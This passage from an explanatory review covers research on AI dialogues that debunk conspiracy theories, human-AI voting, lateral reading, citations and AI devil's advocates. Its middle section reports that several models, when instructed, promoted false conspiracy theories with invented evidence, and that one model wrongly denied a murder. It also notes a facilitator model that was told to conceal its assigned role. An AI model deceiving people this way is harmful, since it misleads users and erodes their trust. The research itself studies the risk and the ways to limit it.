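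*Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the dialogue to test whether people changed their minds because of the evidence or because of the experience of a patient, polite conversation. The effect survived when the model announced that it wanted to change the person's mind, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. Who people think they are talking to matters less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the method also works when people take the AI for a human. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to beliefs tied to an old prejudice in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

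If the evidence is what changes people's minds, the method should work less well when there isn't any yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first study and 1,042 in the second, held conspiratorial views of the event. Some talked to a model that tried to change their minds, some read a list of 15 checked facts, and some had an unrelated conversation.

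In both experiments, the dialogue reduced belief in the person's own theory by about 7 points compared with the irrelevant conversation, roughly half the effect on older theories. It also reduced belief by more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 points after the Trump shooting and 6.5 after the Kirk killing, so the list alone had almost no effect. Facts seem to have little effect unless someone connects them to what a particular person thinks.

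Because almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, the model relied less on facts and argument than in dialogues about older theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, recommended credible sources and asked questions. The researchers suspect that new theories are easier to dislodge because believers have not yet gathered much support for them either. This slightly qualifies the finding of *Just the facts*, since showing that a theory lacks evidence may be enough when there is no counterevidence.

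The evidence for a lasting change in outlook was weaker. Two months later, after a gunman was again found near Trump, people from the debunking group were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. But the Kirk dialogues had no significant effect on what people believed about a church shooting a few weeks later.

The model also showed the old checker's weakness on fast-moving news. In 34 conversations, it wrongly told people that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered. A deeper problem is that some theories about unfolding events will turn out to be true, and a model always instructed to debunk would argue against those too, before anyone could prove it wrong.

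### The same method in reverse

These dialogues could also be used to argue against a true theory or to present made-up evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

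The table shows the average change in belief, again on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the model was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at debunking one. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no real difference, because the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of conversations where the researchers asked it to. One participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation full of invented evidence.

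In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and the arguments for the theories also increased their trust in AI more. A developer who looked only at user ratings would have preferred the version that misled people.

Telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments was the simplest of three things that limited the damage. It cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. This worked partly because the model abandoned the assignment in 15% of conversations, often arguing the opposite side once it began to set out the facts. In the rest, it used true statements and was less persuasive, but retained 64% of the effect. A model can mislead with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context, so checking its claims one by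 one won't catch everything.

The choice of model also mattered. The researchers gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for the theory in 88–97% of conversations, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%. It usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. So developers can build a model that usually resists such instructions, although the other three models rarely did.

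The third was a correction. Straight after the first experiment, people had a second conversation in which they learned that the model had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The person in the second experiment who had become 99% sure about the chemicals finished at 10%. But outside a laboratory, people who had been deceived would rarely get a correction this quick and well informed.

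Truth had some advantages even without help. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking conversations moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in conversations that promoted a theory. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking. It rose by at most 9 points after conversations that promoted the theory, and the increase was not statistically significant for any of the four models.

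### Keeping human and AI judgments apart

Instructing a model to be accurate limits deliberate deception but does little to prevent unintentional errors, such as the denial of Kirk's murder. As long as AI verdicts are sometimes wrong, the result will depend on how people combine them with their own judgments.

Usually, a person sees the AI's verdict and then decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge the claim separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. This amounts to a majority vote among two people and one AI.

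Suppose each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The accuracy of the procedure is then:

> pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases in which the AI is wrong but both people are right, and the third covers cases in which the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the vote is right about 83% of the time.

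Advice does worse because people stick with their first answer. Across ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right. They kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but this helped less because the AI was usually right. At these rates, the same people with the same AI would be accurate only about 75% of the time.

The actual gains were smaller than this example suggests. Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 judgments on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and judging the headlines from the ChatGPT 3.5 experiment. They paired people who had judged the same cases without AI and worked out what each pair would have decided with the AI's vote. The procedure beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and 4.5 on average. The gain was smaller partly because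 people and AI systems tend to get the same cases wrong, so the second person often repeats the AI's mistake.

For the same reason, the procedure does not protect against a bad AI. The vote was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, so it is the better choice only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AI systems in these data were right 77% of the time on average. The procedure also needs people who know something about the task. In one set of hotel reviews, people judging which ones were fake were right only 51% of the time, and in three comparisons there, advice with an explanation did better than the vote. The vote also required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

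It is unclear how far these results apply to a chatbot that argues its case. Most of the AI systems in the reanalysis gave a label or a probability, and the explanations in the extra comparisons were mostly highlighted words or similar examples. People largely ignored that kind of advice, but talking to the GPT-5.1 chatbot shifted people's trust by almost a full point on a five-point scale. If evidence and conversation make people more willing to adopt correct answers, the vote has less advantage over advice, but that willingness would also make people easier to mislead.

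The formula also assumes that the two people make unrelated mistakes, which is a problem for contested claims. Two partisans from the same side are likely to share mistakes and could outvote an AI that was right. Choosing the second person from the other side might help, but Berger and colleagues did not test this.

The vote also doesn't improve the first person's understanding, since they never see the AI's evidence. That matters a good deal to someone who asked about vitamin C to decide whether to keep taking it, but hardly matters when the goal is a correct label, as it is for a platform that flags false posts or a developer who pays people to rate a model's answers.

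## Tracing a claim to its source

When no evidence exists yet to check a claim against, a reader can still find out who first made it, what they based it on, and how it changed as others repeated it.

Teachers and librarians often teach this as SIFT, a four-step routine that resembles the habits of professional fact-checkers. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026) credits the routine to the digital-literacy specialist Mike Caulfield.

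1. Stop before reading further or sharing, and ask whether you know the source.
2. Investigate the source. Educators Technology's *What Is Lateral Reading* (2023) recommends learning about its expertise and agenda before you start reading.
3. Find better coverage of the same claim, from outlets you have reason to trust.
4. Trace claims, quotations and pictures back to their original context.

The steps catch different problems. Anyone who investigates the source of the vitamin C claim will find Linus Pauling's Nobel Prize and may well feel reassured. They would reach the ski-school trial only by tracing the claim further.

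### Why fact-checkers leave the page

Investigating a source and finding better coverage both require lateral reading. The term comes from the education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who watched historians, students and professional fact-checkers evaluate websites. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* that the fact-checkers soon left the site and opened new tabs to learn about it, while historians and students rarely did. The fact-checkers also assessed the sites more accurately and in less time, according to *ReadProbe* (2023), which presents an AI tool for lateral reading.

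Historians read closely for a living, but they did poorly because whoever runs a website controls everything on it. Students tend to look for an abstract, a list of references, a professional design or a respectable domain name, and a lobby group can supply all of these. Checklists such as the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose) encourage readers to spend even longer on the page. Edutopia's *What Fact-Checkers Know About Media Literacy—and Students Should, Too* describes a classroom exercise using minimumwage.com, which presents itself as a nonpartisan source on minimum-wage policy and refers to scientific studies and to staff with advanced degrees. To get full credit, students had to find out which organisation was behind the site and what motives that organisation might have.

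Fact-checkers also practise "click restraint", which means looking over the search results before choosing one. This matters because lateral reading depends on the quality of the other pages a reader finds.

### From a headline to the study behind it

In December 2023, Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reported that people encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate false claims as true. This is a good point to pause before accepting such a surprising claim, since anyone who dislikes fact-checkers would enjoy sharing the headline.

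Scimex, a site that supplies research news to journalists, reproduces a press release from Springer Nature, which publishes the study's journal and benefits when its papers sound striking. *Evaluating the Truthfulness of Fake News Through Online Searches*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, is no more independent, because several of the researchers work there. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, offers better coverage and gives the paper's title, authors and abstract. SciTechDaily prints the full reference at the end of its story. The original source is *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023).

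The 19% figure is in the paper, but the headline misdescribes what the researchers tested. They encouraged ordinary people to search the web and judge for themselves what they found, and gave nobody a fact-check in the sense of a verdict with evidence. The 19% is also a relative increase. The chance that someone would rate a false article as true rose by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 30% to 36%. The headline also omits that people believed true articles more often after searching. A reader who stopped at Scimex might conclude that fact-checks backfire, which this experiment did not test.

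### When searching makes things worse

The actual finding still raises doubts about recommending lateral reading. Aslett and colleagues ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer. The table shows how searching changed the share of articles that people rated as true, in percentage points. The last column subtracts the change for false articles from the change for true ones.

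| Experiment | False articles | True articles | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) | −5.0 |
| 3. As in 2, but three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. As in 2, but only articles on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

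Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. Its effect on discernment, or how well people told true articles from false ones, is much less clear. Discernment rose a little in the two experiments that compared separate groups and fell in the three that asked the same people twice. Those three had no control group that judged the articles twice without searching, and some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Overall, searching seems to have made people more believing without consistently changing their discernment.

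Searching can mislead people who have already spotted a false story. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their rating to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed theirs to "false".

Searching probably raised belief in false articles because of the sites the search engine returned. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's Google results, and the researchers looked up each news site's reliability score from NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% for true articles. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who saw unreliable sites in at least a tenth of their results, but made no difference among people who saw only very reliable sites.

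Researchers call a topic or phrase a "data void" when a search engine finds little credible material on it. Low-quality sites copy one another's stories, so a false claim can appear to have several independent confirmations. Reliable outlets may never mention the claim, and most false stories are never fact-checked.

The search terms people choose can also lead them into a data void. One of the false articles warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those that used both words did. In about 9% of all searches, people copied the article's headline or web address into the search box. Of these searches, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. The gap remained when the researchers excluded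 the original article. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to copy the headline or address.

This evidence for the mechanism is correlational. Participants chose their own search terms, so people already inclined to believe a story may have searched in ways that brought up support for it. But the mechanism would explain why, in the first experiment, searching raised belief in true articles by 10.5 points when they came from obscure sites and by only 4.5 points when they came from well-known ones. Readers who don't know a site have more to learn from seeing its story elsewhere, whether or not the story is true.

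The effect was about as large months later and for articles about COVID-19, so the problem isn't limited to breaking news or obscure subjects. But searching doesn't always raise belief in falsehoods. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of the content in misleading videos before and after an internet search, and the average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Better search results may explain the difference, though the two studies also differed in their material and participants.

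Getting people to search better is hard. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) simulated different ways of turning an article into a search. The quality of the results depended on which part of the article inspired the first query, and on how and how often the searcher reworded it. The researchers then tried to steer real users towards better queries, with limited success. Reading the whole list of results did seem to help, which fits the fact-checkers' habit of click restraint.

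### Teaching people to trace claims

Aslett and colleagues encouraged people to search but did not train them in lateral reading. Courses that teach it have had better results, at least on their own tests.

Brodsky and colleagues studied a first-year civics course at an American university. Four instructors each taught at least one class with lessons in lateral reading and one without. In total, 136 students received the lessons and 94 were in the comparison group. The lessons taught four steps from an earlier list of Caulfield's: looking for trusted work, finding the original, investigating the source, and circling back when stuck. The lessons took six class sessions, with three online assignments.

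Before and after the lessons, students rated how much they trusted four items, such as a photograph of supposedly mutated flowers near the Fukushima nuclear plant, and explained each rating. The researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 4, giving a 4 only to students who had looked beyond the page and reached the right conclusion. One item was a story about a child's skull at an alleged sex-trafficking site in Arizona. A student looked up the publisher on Wikipedia, learned that employees of the right-wing site Breitbart had founded it, and then read in a fact-check that the story was false.

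Before the lessons, 7% of students got the top score of 4 on at least one item. Afterwards, 61% of the taught students did. They averaged 1.07 top scores out of four, compared with 0.03 in the other classes. They did best on items labelled as possible fake news, where 44% got the top score, and worst on items that required them to weigh an organisation's evidence, where 14% did.

These figures show that students learned a procedure, but they are weaker evidence that students' judgment improved. A student who reached the right answer by reading the page carefully got a low score, and so did one who searched but didn't mention it. The comparison students had no particular reason to mention searching. Of the taught students, 39% never got a top score. The researchers did not retest anyone later to see whether the habit lasted.

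The course also illustrates why self-reports are a poor measure. Before any teaching, students said they used these strategies between "sometimes" and "often", but almost none of them used them on the test.

Larger school studies had similar results. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* randomly assigned whole classes in an urban school district and found that students who were taught lateral reading became better at judging the credibility of online material. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues) evaluated a similar course taken by 2,278 pupils. These pupils used lateral reading more than a comparison group, and the 994 who took a later test had kept their gains. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled studies of lateral reading and other ways of teaching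 people to assess sources, and found small to moderate effects.

The strongest test of discernment had less encouraging results. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (*Psychological Science*, 2026) reports a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. One group learned to read laterally to judge whether news outlets were trustworthy. Another learned to search for information about specific claims. Discernment improved slightly in both groups, but not all of the effects were statistically distinguishable from zero. Two weeks later, all groups had improved, including the control group, and they no longer differed reliably. Practice with the test might explain why the control group caught up.

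On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while online search raised trust in trustworthy ones. The trial found no sign that either method backfired, so encouraging people to search does not inevitably cause the rise in false belief that Aslett and colleagues found. Teaching a search strategy may prevent that rise, but the trials also differed in their news, countries and instructions.

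A short lesson for adults therefore seems to help much less than several weeks of classes. But the results can't be compared directly, because the civics course graded students on using the method and the German trial measured discernment.

### Citations in AI answers

AI assistants can search for sources themselves and link to them under their answers. A link makes an answer easier to check, but it can also make people think they don't need to check it.

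In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 generated the answers, which had no citations, one or five. Some people saw links to relevant pages, and others saw links from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant.

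Random links also raised trust, but by less. The researchers' estimates, adjusted for participants' backgrounds, imply that relevant links added about 0.39 points and random links about 0.13. The system wrote each answer first and then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even a relevant link could support an answer but was not its source.

People checked links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. The researchers counted a link as checked if someone moved the mouse over its number, which showed the web address. Answers with checked links got lower trust ratings, but people may have checked because they already had doubts. When people checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than one without links.

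The experiment measured trust but did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't show whether links helped or harmed anyone's judgment. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues that did make this comparison. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones, while explanations tended to increase reliance on both. So links can improve appropriate reliance, although many users never look at them.

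### Matching claims to evidence

A link to a twenty-page paper leaves most of the checking to the reader. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, a system that breaks both an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches the two sets. The user can see which of the answer's claims have support, which have none, and what the answer left out.

The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one summarising four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending one of those papers against criticism. Participants edited one draft in PaperTrail and the other in an ordinary interface that showed the source passage when they clicked on a citation.

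Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail (3.68 on a seven-point scale) than without it (4.22). They edited about the same amount either way. On a scale where 1 means an untouched draft, the edited texts averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the new interface may have taken attention away from the editing, and some participants were short of time.

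Scepticism does little good if the editor changes nothing. However, the study counted changed words rather than corrected mistakes, so an editor who fixed one wrong number would have improved the draft but barely changed the score. Someone who rewrote every sentence and kept the wrong number would have looked very independent. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.

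PaperTrail can miss claims, which can make a well-supported answer look unsupported. In tests, its method for extracting claims recovered 88% of the claims in one collection of scientific texts and 62% in another, although the second collection had less reliable labels.

### Attaching links, tracing the chain, or guiding the reader

An assistant could help with sources by attaching links to its answer, tracing the claim and reporting each step, or guiding the person through the search. Experiments on one of these methods provide little evidence about the others.

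The most direct evidence is about attached links. Ding and colleagues measured how links affect trust, and Kim and colleagues measured how they affect reliance. The GPT-5.1 fact-checker also cited sources, but it gave a verdict as well, so its results can't separate the effect of the links from the effect of the verdict.

PaperTrail tests tracing only partially. It connects an answer to passages in a fixed set of papers, but it does not follow a claim across the web to the person who first made it. A full trace would do that and report what changed along the way. None of these experiments gave people such a report and measured whether they judged the claim better. The report would take little effort to read, and readers could check each step. But an assistant that searched with the user's own words could end up in the same data void as the user, then present three copies of one story as three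 sources.

Researchers have tested guidance mainly without a conversational assistant. Teachers provided it in the civics course, but written instructions may be enough. An experiment by a team that included Nicolae Nistor found no significant difference between written training in lateral reading and training by people. Both mainly helped participants recognise fake news and had little effect on how they judged true stories. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* tested a pop-up that recommended lateral reading. It found some evidence that the technique helps, but participants could ignore the advice, so the link between the pop-up and their behaviour is indirect. Among AI tools, *ReadProbe* is a demonstration, and a search copilot that prompts people with questions is closer to Socratic questioning.

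Of the three, only guidance is designed to teach people to trace claims themselves, but it also takes the most effort. *Moving Beyond Willpower* argues that strategies such as SIFT ask people to overcome habit, bias and loyalty to favourite content creators at the moment they encounter a claim. Users don't even hover over a link in nine in ten cited answers, so many would probably skip a guided search as well. An assistant could trace most claims itself and guide users only when they want to learn or when the claim is important enough to justify ten minutes of work.

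## Devil's advocacy against the prevailing view

People who agree with each other have little reason to check a claim or trace its source, and devil's advocacy is meant to give them one. An assigned objection should keep a group from settling on an early favourite. It should also prompt members to share facts the others don't know and to consider options nobody has proposed. A chatbot can raise the same objection with one person, but there are no colleagues in that conversation to share what only they know.

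### The hidden-profile task

Psychologists study these effects with the hidden-profile task, in which a group can find the best option only by pooling what each member privately knows. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or being a know-it-all, and each student saw only six.

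| Candidate | Full record | What each student saw |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7 good points, 3 bad | 3 good points, 3 bad |
| A, B and D | 4 good points, 6 bad | 4 good points, 2 bad |

Candidate C was clearly the best, but six of C's good points were split among the three students, two each. The bad points of the other candidates were split in the same way. Most students therefore initially preferred A, B or D, and a group that simply voted would have picked one of them.

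Discussion often fails to correct the mistake. Facts that everyone knows come up more often because any member can mention them, and people tend to repeat facts that support their own preference. When Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option if every member had all the information, but only 18% did if the information was split among them.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps by grouping students according to the preferences they gave before the discussion. When all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the right one, C. When members disagreed but nobody preferred C, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose C. When members disagreed and one of them preferred C, 26 of 42 groups (62%) did.

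Recordings of the discussions fit the proposed mechanism. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. They were also less prone to repeating what everyone already knew. Even groups without a supporter of C talked more about C if they disagreed, and this statistically accounted for their higher success rate. But the researchers did not control how much each group talked about C, so this link is weaker evidence than the success rates.

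Disagreement alone also has a modest benefit. It raised the share of groups that hired the right pilot from 7% to 26%, which was barely statistically significant. Stasser and Titus had found no benefit, although their attempt to create disagreement often failed. A dissenter who favoured the right answer helped far more, but a devil's advocate won't necessarily favour it. With four candidates, an advocate who attacks one wrong choice may well recommend another.

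### Sincere and assigned dissent

The students in the pilot experiment disagreed because they had reached different conclusions. A devil's advocate disagrees because someone asked them to.

Assigned dissent seems to improve group decisions. Management researchers have mostly studied it alongside dialectical inquiry, in which a group confronts a plan with a counterplan based on opposite assumptions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of this research for the conclusion that such techniques raise the quality of decisions. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, also reports that both techniques outperform giving groups expert advice without any conflict. But the techniques also add structure to a discussion, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn might be the reason they help.

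In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) tested devil's advocacy alone on a hidden-profile task. Teams with an advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. The researchers caution that the benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to see. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in a related experiment that groups following an advocacy procedure discussed more facts, both those everyone knew and those only one member knew.

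Sincere dissent seems to work better than devil's advocacy. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation someone should get. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low sum. In some versions, another person argued for a high sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical and preprogrammed, so only the participant's belief about the dissenter's sincerity could make a difference.

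Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate held the assigned view and that another didn't, but they did not know what the third believed. People produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the advocates. An earlier study had found that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to shore up their original view, which may explain the difference.

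The advocate who really held the assigned view also did worse. Apparently, knowing that the advocate believed the objection was not enough to make people take it as seriously as unprompted dissent. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, whereas you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

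### Whether an AI system can dissent sincerely

A language model instructed to oppose the group is playing a role, because its position is fixed before anyone gives their reasons and a good reply won't change it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They suggest that a model could present "genuine opposing viewpoints" without risking any member's standing in the group. Avoiding that risk is a plausible advantage, since human advocates worry about whether the others will accept them. But better arguments won't be enough if listeners discount whatever an assigned opponent says.

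Designers could hide the fact that the model was assigned to disagree. Chiang and colleagues told participants that a devil's advocate would join them and gave it a red skull as its picture. In the later *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) instructed the model not to reveal what kind of message it was sending. An unlabelled objection may be more persuasive, but readers could mistake it for the model's own assessment. Neither experiment compared labelled with unlabelled objections.

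A more honest option would be a model that first judges the question independently and objects only when it disagrees with the group. It would not strictly be a devil's advocate, but its objections would carry some information about the answer. The pilot experiment suggests that a dissenter who favours the right option is much more useful than one who doesn't.

### Challenging the majority or the machine

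Chiang and colleagues ran an early test of AI devil's advocates with GPT-3.5, now several generations old. The 350 participants worked in 120 small groups and predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw the recommendation of a separate AI system called RiskComp, discussed the case with the group, and predicted again. The majority decided the group's answer.

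The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with relatively few previous offences. For these defendants, its recommendations in the experiment were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the other defendants. Groups therefore had good reason to question it.

Two of the four versions of the advocate opposed the group's initial majority, and the other two opposed RiskComp. In each pair, one version posted three short critical points at the start and nothing more, while the other took part in the discussion, replying only when someone argued for the position it opposed.

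Of the four advocates, only the interactive one that opposed RiskComp significantly improved accuracy compared with having no advocate (by about 0.14 standard deviations, p = 0.047). With four comparisons against the same control group, one result this close to the significance threshold could easily be chance.

Chiang and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy as a sign that these groups relied on RiskComp more appropriately. But they found no significant change in how often the groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, which is the mistake an advocate against AI advice should prevent. The gain in accuracy also came mainly from the kinds of defendants that RiskComp had been trained on, so the advocate helped least where RiskComp was least reliable.

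The groups with this advocate wrote about 200 more words than groups without one but rated their own performance lowest of any condition, averaging 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for groups whose advocate opposed RiskComp only at the start. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups without an advocate did. Constant argument may have made the discussion unpleasant. The lower performance ratings may also have been more realistic, because RiskComp was right only 56% of the time overall and nobody could be sure about these defendants.

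Neither advocate against the majority had a significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the model's arguments were too weak to change a majority's mind, or that being challenged made members less willing to talk. The chat logs support the first explanation. The advocate sometimes repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had, and one participant proposed to "let the devil dance by its own". A current model would probably argue better, so GPT-3.5's failure is weak evidence of what such an advocate could achieve today.

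### A facilitator with three jobs

Córdova and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a hidden-profile task. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post and told them that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four and the others had three each, but three of A's four were each visible to only one member.

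Some groups worked alone, while in others an AI facilitator followed the chat and sent a message when it predicted that one would help. It wrote either to the whole group or privately to each member. It could send a summary, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate. As devil's advocate, it named the group's current favourite and gave reasons to prefer an alternative, in fewer than 75 words and without inventing any ratings.

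| Message | When it was most likely | Saw it, private facilitator | Saw it, shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Several points under discussion at once | 98% | 100% |
| Devil's advocacy | Quick agreement without objections | 56% | 76% |
| Nudge | A member had said little | 22% | 59% |

Without an AI facilitator, all three members chose A, the best candidate, in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). With one, all three did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%), whether its messages were private or shared. This is a large improvement, especially since the facilitator was not told which candidate was best.

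The effect of devil's advocacy alone is unknown, because the facilitated groups had access to all three kinds of message. Comparing groups that received an objection with groups that didn't wouldn't isolate that effect either, since the model objected mainly when a group agreed too quickly. Researchers would have to assign some groups a facilitator that only summarises and others a facilitator that only objects.

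The summaries may well have produced much of the effect. Almost everyone saw one, and the model was instructed to list how many "exceptional" ratings each candidate had received so far, which is the count that determines the right answer. Its instructions also specified which kinds of information each member held, for example that one of them had the ratings for mentorship and teaching. It could therefore ask the right person for a missing fact, which a chatbot in an ordinary discussion usually couldn't do.

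The task also limited what a devil's advocate could add. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so before the AI wrote anything, most groups probably already had sincere disagreement and at least one member who favored A, the correct choice. An advocate should matter more in a group that starts out united behind a wrong answer. Only 7% of the student groups in that situation found the right pilot.

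The chat logs give mixed support to the idea that objections bring out private knowledge. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about A, compared with 1.7 in groups with no facilitator. Private facilitation raised the average only to 1.9, which was not a significant increase, although those groups spent less time repeating what everyone knew.

There is little sign that the facilitator reduced agreement. Facilitated groups exchanged about as many messages as the others, and roughly 60% more of their messages expressed agreement with a choice. Their odds of a unanimous vote, for any candidate, were more than four times as high. Because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, some of the improvement may have come from winning over a last holdout in groups that already leaned towards the right answer. That would be useful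 to a hiring committee, but a devil's advocate is meant to challenge the prevailing view.

### When one member has less power

An AI's objection could also help someone who disagrees but is afraid to say so. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors had instructions to value stability and could recommend a bonus for the junior, whose situation called for a more ambitious choice. Each group made one decision in an ordinary chat and another with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

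With the AI present, participants' average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and the juniors' rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Satisfaction with the process also increased. One junior explained, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Participants felt slightly safer speaking up and reported slightly more mental effort, but neither change was significant. With only 12 juniors, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on either.

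*Voice for the Voiceless* is a longer account with 96 participants. It appears to include the same 12 groups, because the juniors' scores match, so it does not confirm the result independently. It adds 12 groups in which the junior could secretly send opinions to the AI, which reworded them and presented them as its own. This was meant to protect the juniors, but it made them feel less safe, with an average safety rating of 3.17 compared with 4.25 for juniors in ordinary chats.

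One reason was that the seniors didn't take the AI seriously. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one of them said. The juniors had made the effort to pass on an opinion, then watched the group disregard it. *Voice for the Voiceless* suggests that an AI objection can make dissenters feel less alone, but is a poor substitute for speaking up themselves.

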